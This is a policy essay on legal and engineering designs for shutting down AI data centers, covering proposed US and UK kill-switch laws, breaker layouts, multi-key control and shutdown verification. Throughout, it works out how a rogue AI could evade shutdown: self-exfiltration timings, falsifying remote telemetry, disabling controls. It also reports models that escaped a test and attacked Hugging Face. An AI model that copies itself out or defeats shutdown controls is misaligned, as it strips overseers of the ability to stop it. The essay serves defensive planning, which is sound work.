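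Copying a two-terabyte model can take less than half an hour, so even a judge who issued a restraining order the same day would probably be too late. The copy would not need a large data center either. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the number needed to hold the model is:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 25 processors

Four standard servers with eight H100s each would be enough. Together they would draw about 40 kilowatts, which is the peak demand of ten homes by ERCOT's rule of thumb. A site that size would not need its own power plant, and a utility would have no reason to notice it.

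*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organization RAND in which participants acted as senior national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. Participants also disagreed sharply about what to do depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so officials might lose more time working out who was responsible. *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that faster ways to shut down data centers may be only "a minor palliative" if people notice an AI's growing power too late.

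Cutting the power could still reduce what the AI can do. Four servers can run far fewer copies of an agent than a campus can, and an AI that needs thousands of processors would have trouble finding them elsewhere without attracting attention. But a power cut would work much better if someone had already disconnected the site from the internet, because otherwise the AI could keep copying itself to other computers while the batteries and generators lasted.

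## Proposals for a shutdown that outsiders can order or operate

Most proposals for an AI "kill switch" would give officials the authority to order a shutdown, and some would also require AI companies to be able to carry out the order. If a company refused, officials would need their own way to stop the computers, such as equipment that lets an outsider cut the power. The utility's switches provide part of that equipment at a campus on the public grid, but someone would have to build it at an off-grid campus.

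### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or stop its AI. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The details below come from a draft dated July 13.

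The bill covers a company if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the system down. The secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules.

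Any of these incidents, if it happened outside a structured test, would allow the secretary to issue an order:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
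- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario."

Officials could act before anyone died, because an AI system hiding from a monitor is enough to justify an order. The last trigger, pursuing an unintended goal, is very broad. It arguably covers a coding agent that cheats on a task, which agents do fairly often. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the secretary would decide what is proportionate.

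The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order, so the machines would normally stay off during the dispute, as a reactor does under an immediately effective NRC order.

The bill does not mention electricity or data centers. A company could comply using software alone. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down an AI, which could cover the power supply.

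The bill also does not cover most of the companies that control the power. VoltaGrid, which runs the plant at Stargate Frontier, sells electricity, not AI, so the secretary could not use this law to make it stop its engines. A company that publishes its model's files for anyone to download could not stop the copies running on other people's machines either. The secretary would have to consider how companies release their models when updating the definitions, but new definitions would not recover files that people have already downloaded.

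### Would the penalties be high enough?

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For one that barely meets the revenue threshold, this is about 15 times what it earns from the AI:

$500 million ÷ 365 days ≈ $1.4 million a day

The penalty is much less severe for the largest companies. At Thomas's rates, the maximum penalty would be 61% to 73% of the daily revenue from a one-gigawatt campus. A company could defy the order and still earn more than it paid in penalties, at least for a while.

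The secretary could impose the penalty only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The company would probably worry more about a lawsuit. The bill lets the secretary refer a violation to the attorney general, who could ask a federal judge for an injunction, and a judge can punish executives who ignore one.

### The incident that prompted the bill

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated research environment and then attacked the site. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes, and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others.

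The department could dispute both points. The bill defines "red-teaming," one kind of structured test, as happening in a controlled environment, which these models had left. The requirement to offer the AI to others is in the definition of a covered company but not in the definition of covered technology, so a company that sells one large model might have to be able to shut down its unreleased ones too. Congress could settle this by changing a few words, and it should, because companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them.

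### Where the bill stands

The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors as of October 19, including two Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce it again, though by then his party will control the House and he will be its fourth-ranking Democrat.

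Supporters argue that reliable controls would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI.

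### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

A British proposal comes closer to a switch that officials could operate themselves. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of a whole data center or of AI systems running there. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, and by June 2026 eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, had signed it.

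The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems. The compromise would also have to pose a "catastrophic risk," such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. An AI pursuing an unintended goal would not meet this test by itself.

The amendment would also put duties on the data center's operator, whereas the American bill deals with the company that offers the AI. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, provide a secure way for the minister to reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting.

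If an operator broke these rules or seemed about to, the minister could get powers to close the premises and "turn off systems or require that they be turned off." The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. The amendment would let ministers write rules requiring shutdown equipment, and those rules could cover the power supply, but it does not mention electricity or require a switch outside the site.

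The bill then went to the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat Lord Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers that would include shutting down data centers. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

| Proposal or law | Who could order a shutdown | What companies must have ready | Could an outsider cut the power? |
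|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US homeland security secretary | A way for the AI company to stop its own system | The bill does not provide for it |
| Sobel's amendment | British minister | Equipment, a secure channel and regular exercises at the data center | Possibly, if the operator broke the rules |
| Texas's Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT, through the utility | Disconnection equipment at new large sites | Yes, but only the grid supply and only in a shortage |

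### The British government's refusal

On September 11, 2026, the government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, the government rejected it because it thought blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use it, or build another like it, elsewhere.

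Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, was sympathetic to the idea of a shutdown switch. But Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that he thought one country's switch would be mostly ineffective unless AI companies and the operators of the rest of the infrastructure cooperated.

The government's argument is strong for a model running in Texas but much weaker for one running in Britain. A minister who could shut down a British data center could stop whatever was running there, even if other copies of the model survived abroad. The argument would also be much less persuasive if made in the United States, where a large share of the world's AI computing takes place.

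While refusing a specific power to shut down AI, the government was seeking to widen a more general power in the same bill. Clause 43 lets ministers give directions to regulated companies when a compromise of their computer systems threatens national security. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, published a week before the refusal, shows that the government wanted to extend these directions to other companies that carry out or support essential activities. In an urgent case, ministers could add companies to those covered for up to 28 days without Parliament's prior approval.

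A minister might try to use such a direction to stop an AI at a British data center. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43*, an MP noted that the directions could interrupt businesses and would override conflicting legal duties. But the clause was not written for a runaway AI, and an operator would probably argue that ministers need a clearer power to turn off its whole site.

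Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a government amendment of October 19 would help officials learn how AI incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same measure and says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections might show officials when a shutdown was necessary, but would not give them a way to carry it out.

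### Why use the power supply?

A software shutdown is more precise than a power cut, but a capable AI might be able to interfere with it. Semafor raised this objection to the Lieu bill, noting that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the controls meant to stop them.

A breaker that responds only to its own wiring is much harder for an AI to defeat. Every processor needs electricity, and a gigawatt power plant is too big to hide. A power cut would work even if officials did not understand the AI, had no access to the company's systems or could not tell which program was causing the harm.

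Governments could also find and stop computing through the chips it runs on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes what governments would need for a coordinated halt. Much of it concerns tracking AI chips, gathering them in registered data centers and monitoring what they do. A register of these sites would complement a power cut-off, because officials can only cut the power to a site they know about, and the register would show whether the company that runs it had machines elsewhere.

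### Where to cut the power at a one-gigawatt campus

Suppose an off-grid campus has ten buildings, each using 100 MW. Gas generators and large batteries feed a common bus at 34,500 volts, and two cables run from it to each building, either of which can carry the full load. At that voltage, a 3,000-ampere breaker can carry:

√3 × 34,500 volts × 3,000 amperes ≈ 179 MW

One breaker per cable is therefore enough, for a total of 20. Opening all 20 would cut the buildings off from both the generators and the large batteries, even if every engine kept running. The cut-off would also have to stop any backup generators wired directly to the buildings from starting, and disconnect the servers from any batteries inside. It should disable the backup generators first, since losing the main supply would start them, as it would have at Strasbourg.

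Breakers sometimes stick. If each has a 99% chance of opening on command, the chance that all 20 open is only 82%:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A second breaker on each cable would raise the chance of cutting all 20 cables to 99.8% if the two breakers failed independently, since both would then stick only once in 10,000 attempts. They would need separate control wiring, or a single fault could disable both.

Operators could also stop the generators or close the fuel valve. Both are useful as backup measures, but there might be more than 200 engines to stop, and gas left in the pipe could keep them running for a while after the valve closed.

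A simpler layout would carry power from the plant to the buildings at a much higher voltage. At 138,000 volts, the same current delivers 717 MW, so two breakers could carry the whole load. An independent company could own the breakers and house them in a small fenced station, as a utility owns the switches outside a grid-supplied campus. But the developer would have to buy large transformers for both ends of the line, which could delay the campus.

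### Keeping the AI away from the switch

The cut-off should not rely on the campus's computers, network or power. It would need its own wiring and a small battery to trip the breakers, and people should also be able to open them by hand. The control should be able to open the breakers but not close them. Closing them should require a person with a key at the switchgear, so that someone who got into the control could cause an outage but could not restart an AI that officials had shut down.

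A switch operated from another city has the same problem as remote control of generators. If the switch cut the power whenever its communications link failed, one damaged cable could shut down the campus, but if it left the power on, an AI could keep itself running by disabling the link.

One compromise is a timer that would give technicians, say, six hours to repair a cable before the campus shut down. But an AI that had cut the link deliberately would also have those six hours, enough to send 13 copies of a two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection. Staff would therefore have to treat a lost link as a possible attack and consider disconnecting the site from the internet right away.

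The other option is a switch that officials can operate only in person, perhaps in a locked building at the edge of the campus. Nobody could break into it over a network, but officials could take hours to get there. A government could avoid that delay by keeping an inspector on site, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. Covering the post would take about five people, whose salaries would be tiny compared with the revenue of a one-gigawatt campus.

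### Who should hold the keys

A shutdown switch that one person can operate can be misused if that person is corrupt or deceived. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person who is asleep or opposed prevent a shutdown. Other fields often solve this problem by giving keys to several people and requiring some of them, but not all, to act together.

Suppose five people hold keys. Each has a 90% chance of responding within an hour, and an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining any given key. If these events are independent, the probabilities are:

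| Keys needed | Enough holders respond within an hour | Attacker gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| Any 2 | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| Any 3 | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| Any 4 | 92% | 0.000005% |
| All 5 | 59% | 0.00000001% |

Requiring three of the five keys instead of one lowers reliability by less than 1% and makes a shutdown with stolen keys far less likely. The keyholders might be a safety regulator, a judge, a homeland security official, the state's emergency manager and the campus operator. The operator could then take part in the decision but not block it, and the two federal agencies would need a third keyholder to act.

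The real odds would be worse, because the events are not independent. An AI might send the same convincing false evidence to all five holders, or a storm might cut off all their phones. The holders should work for different organizations and be able to check the facts without relying on the campus or one another.

### Stopping without breaking the plant

An orderly shutdown should start with disconnecting the internet cables, which takes seconds. Bringing a full gigawatt down gently takes about seven to ten minutes at the rate gas turbines can ramp, and operators could do it by disconnecting one building a minute. In ten minutes, a ten-gigabit connection could carry 750 gigabytes out, more than a third of a two-terabyte model.

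In a more urgent case, the cut-off could open all the breakers at once. With nothing to power, the generators would speed up until their protective systems closed the fuel valves. Engineers have to prepare for this anyway, because an electrical fault could have the same effect. The batteries on the bus could also absorb some of the power if they weren't fully charged. This method carries some risk of damage, so the rules should specify who may choose it.

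Cooling, lighting and fire detection should stay on when the servers lose power. The servers stop producing heat, but the equipment still holds some, and running the cooling pumps for a few more minutes can protect it. People working in the buildings also need lights and alarms.

Investigators will want to know what the AI was doing. The Lieu bill would require a company to preserve the model and its activity records when it received an order. The model will remain on the storage drives, but cutting the power will erase anything held only in the servers' working memory. An independent recorder could keep a copy of the logs outside the AI's reach.

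### Proving that the site is off

It is surprisingly hard to prove that a large campus is completely off. The four servers that could hold a two-terabyte model would use only a tiny part of a gigawatt:

40 kilowatts ÷ 1,000,000 kilowatts = 0.004%

A meter with an error of 0.2% of the campus's full load could miss 2 MW, enough to run 50 such groups of servers. This much power use could also go unnoticed among the loads from cooling and safety equipment. Officials would therefore need sensitive meters on each building and a check that the circuits left on do not feed any servers.

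Inspectors can check in person that the breakers are open, lock them in that position, and use heat cameras to look for warm racks. The Lieu bill would require Homeland Security to verify a shutdown by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or another forensic review. It would be better to require an inspection every time, because an AI that can deceive its own operator could also falsify remote data. Alberta's regulator needed inspectors even for a bitcoin mine with four generators.

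The cut-off also needs regular tests. The operator could shut down one building at a time, ideally during planned maintenance. Shutting down each building for four hours once a year would cost less than 0.05% of the campus's annual revenue, or about $5 million at Thomas's rates. These tests would not show whether the plant could survive losing all ten buildings at once, so engineers should test that before the campus opens.

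### Misuse by governments and attackers

Critics can reasonably worry that a government would use the switch for its own purposes. A president might threaten to shut down a company that had criticized the administration or refused to do military work. The US government has already used its power over exports to restrict access to Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Politico reports that foreign governments are increasingly wary of American control over the AI they use, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to counter talk of a US "kill switch."

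A law can reduce this risk by defining the emergency narrowly, requiring a judge's prior approval, limiting how long an order lasts and compensating a company for a wrongful shutdown. Sobel's amendment would also require ministers to report to Parliament within seven days. The Lieu bill has weaker protections. It requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and it would not require a judge to approve an order beforehand.

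These rules would restrain only a government that obeys its courts. One that ignored them could send armed officers to the campus even without a switch. But the switch would make such abuse faster and less visible, which is a good reason to require several key holders from outside the government.

A foreign military or a criminal group could also do a great deal of damage with a switch that works over a network, especially if every campus used the same design. A local switch that needs three keys is much harder to abuse, and attackers would still have to get past the guards to reach it. For most commercial campuses, this protection is probably worth the hours officials might lose traveling to the site.

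### What a false alarm would cost

By Thomas's estimate, a one-gigawatt campus that shut down by mistake for 12 hours would lose $14 million to $16 million in revenue. If this happened once in ten years, the average cost would be less than $2 million a year.

Ordinary breakdowns are likely to cost more than false alarms. Abilene has gone offline for days at a time, and a three-day outage at a one-gigawatt campus would cost $82 million to $99 million. If false alarms are as rare as this example assumes, the owner's lost revenue is a weak reason to oppose a cut-off. But one false alarm could make officials slower to act the next time, when the danger might be real.

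### Hospitals and other users

Isolating a whole site would also cut off customers who have nothing to do with the emergency, as at Strasbourg. At an AI data center, these customers may include hospitals, emergency services and utilities. The Lieu bill partly addresses this problem. The secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and the company would have to warn users of a shutdown where practicable.

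Separate controls for each building would let officials shut down only part of a campus, if they knew where the AI was running. Hospitals could also arrange to switch to another service when theirs stops. But if they switched to the same model at another data center, the model would keep running despite the shutdown. They would need an earlier version or another company's AI, and staff who can manage for a few hours without either. Rules under the Lieu bill might require switching to a backup system or an earlier version, among other measures.

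### Computing that moves abroad

If one country requires a cut-off, companies might build their data centers in another. The cost of the equipment probably would not drive many away. Even if the cut-off cost $50 million, which is only a guess, it would add 1% to the roughly $5 billion cost of a gigawatt power plant. Companies might worry more that a government would use the cut-off.

Moving a finished campus to another country would be slow, because the company would need land, fuel and permits there, and US export rules might not allow it to take its best chips. But a company that already had computing capacity abroad could move the model itself much sooner.

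Countries could address this with an agreement that required cut-offs at every large AI data center and set out when to use them together. Each government would probably insist on operating the cut-offs on its own territory, so the others would need proof that the sites were off. An agreement among the few countries with most of the computing power would be worth having even if others stayed out, because the AI would have fewer places to run.

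### The security case against an outside switch

Some AI systems may be most valuable during an attack. If the military uses a model to defend its networks, an enemy would want to shut it down at the start of a war. A rogue AI might want to shut down the systems governments use to find and contain it. A campus with its own power plant, fuel and guards, and no switch that outsiders can operate, would be much harder to disable.

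This is a good argument for protecting a small number of defensive systems, but a much weaker one for protecting every commercial campus from outside control. If an enemy cannot switch off a campus, its own government may not be able to either. For a defensive site, the switch could stay inside a military base, with keys held by officers who do not run the AI.

However, xAI may run military and commercial work on the same machines. If the military needed some of that work to continue during an emergency, xAI would have to move it to a separate building with its own power supply so that officials could shut down the rest.
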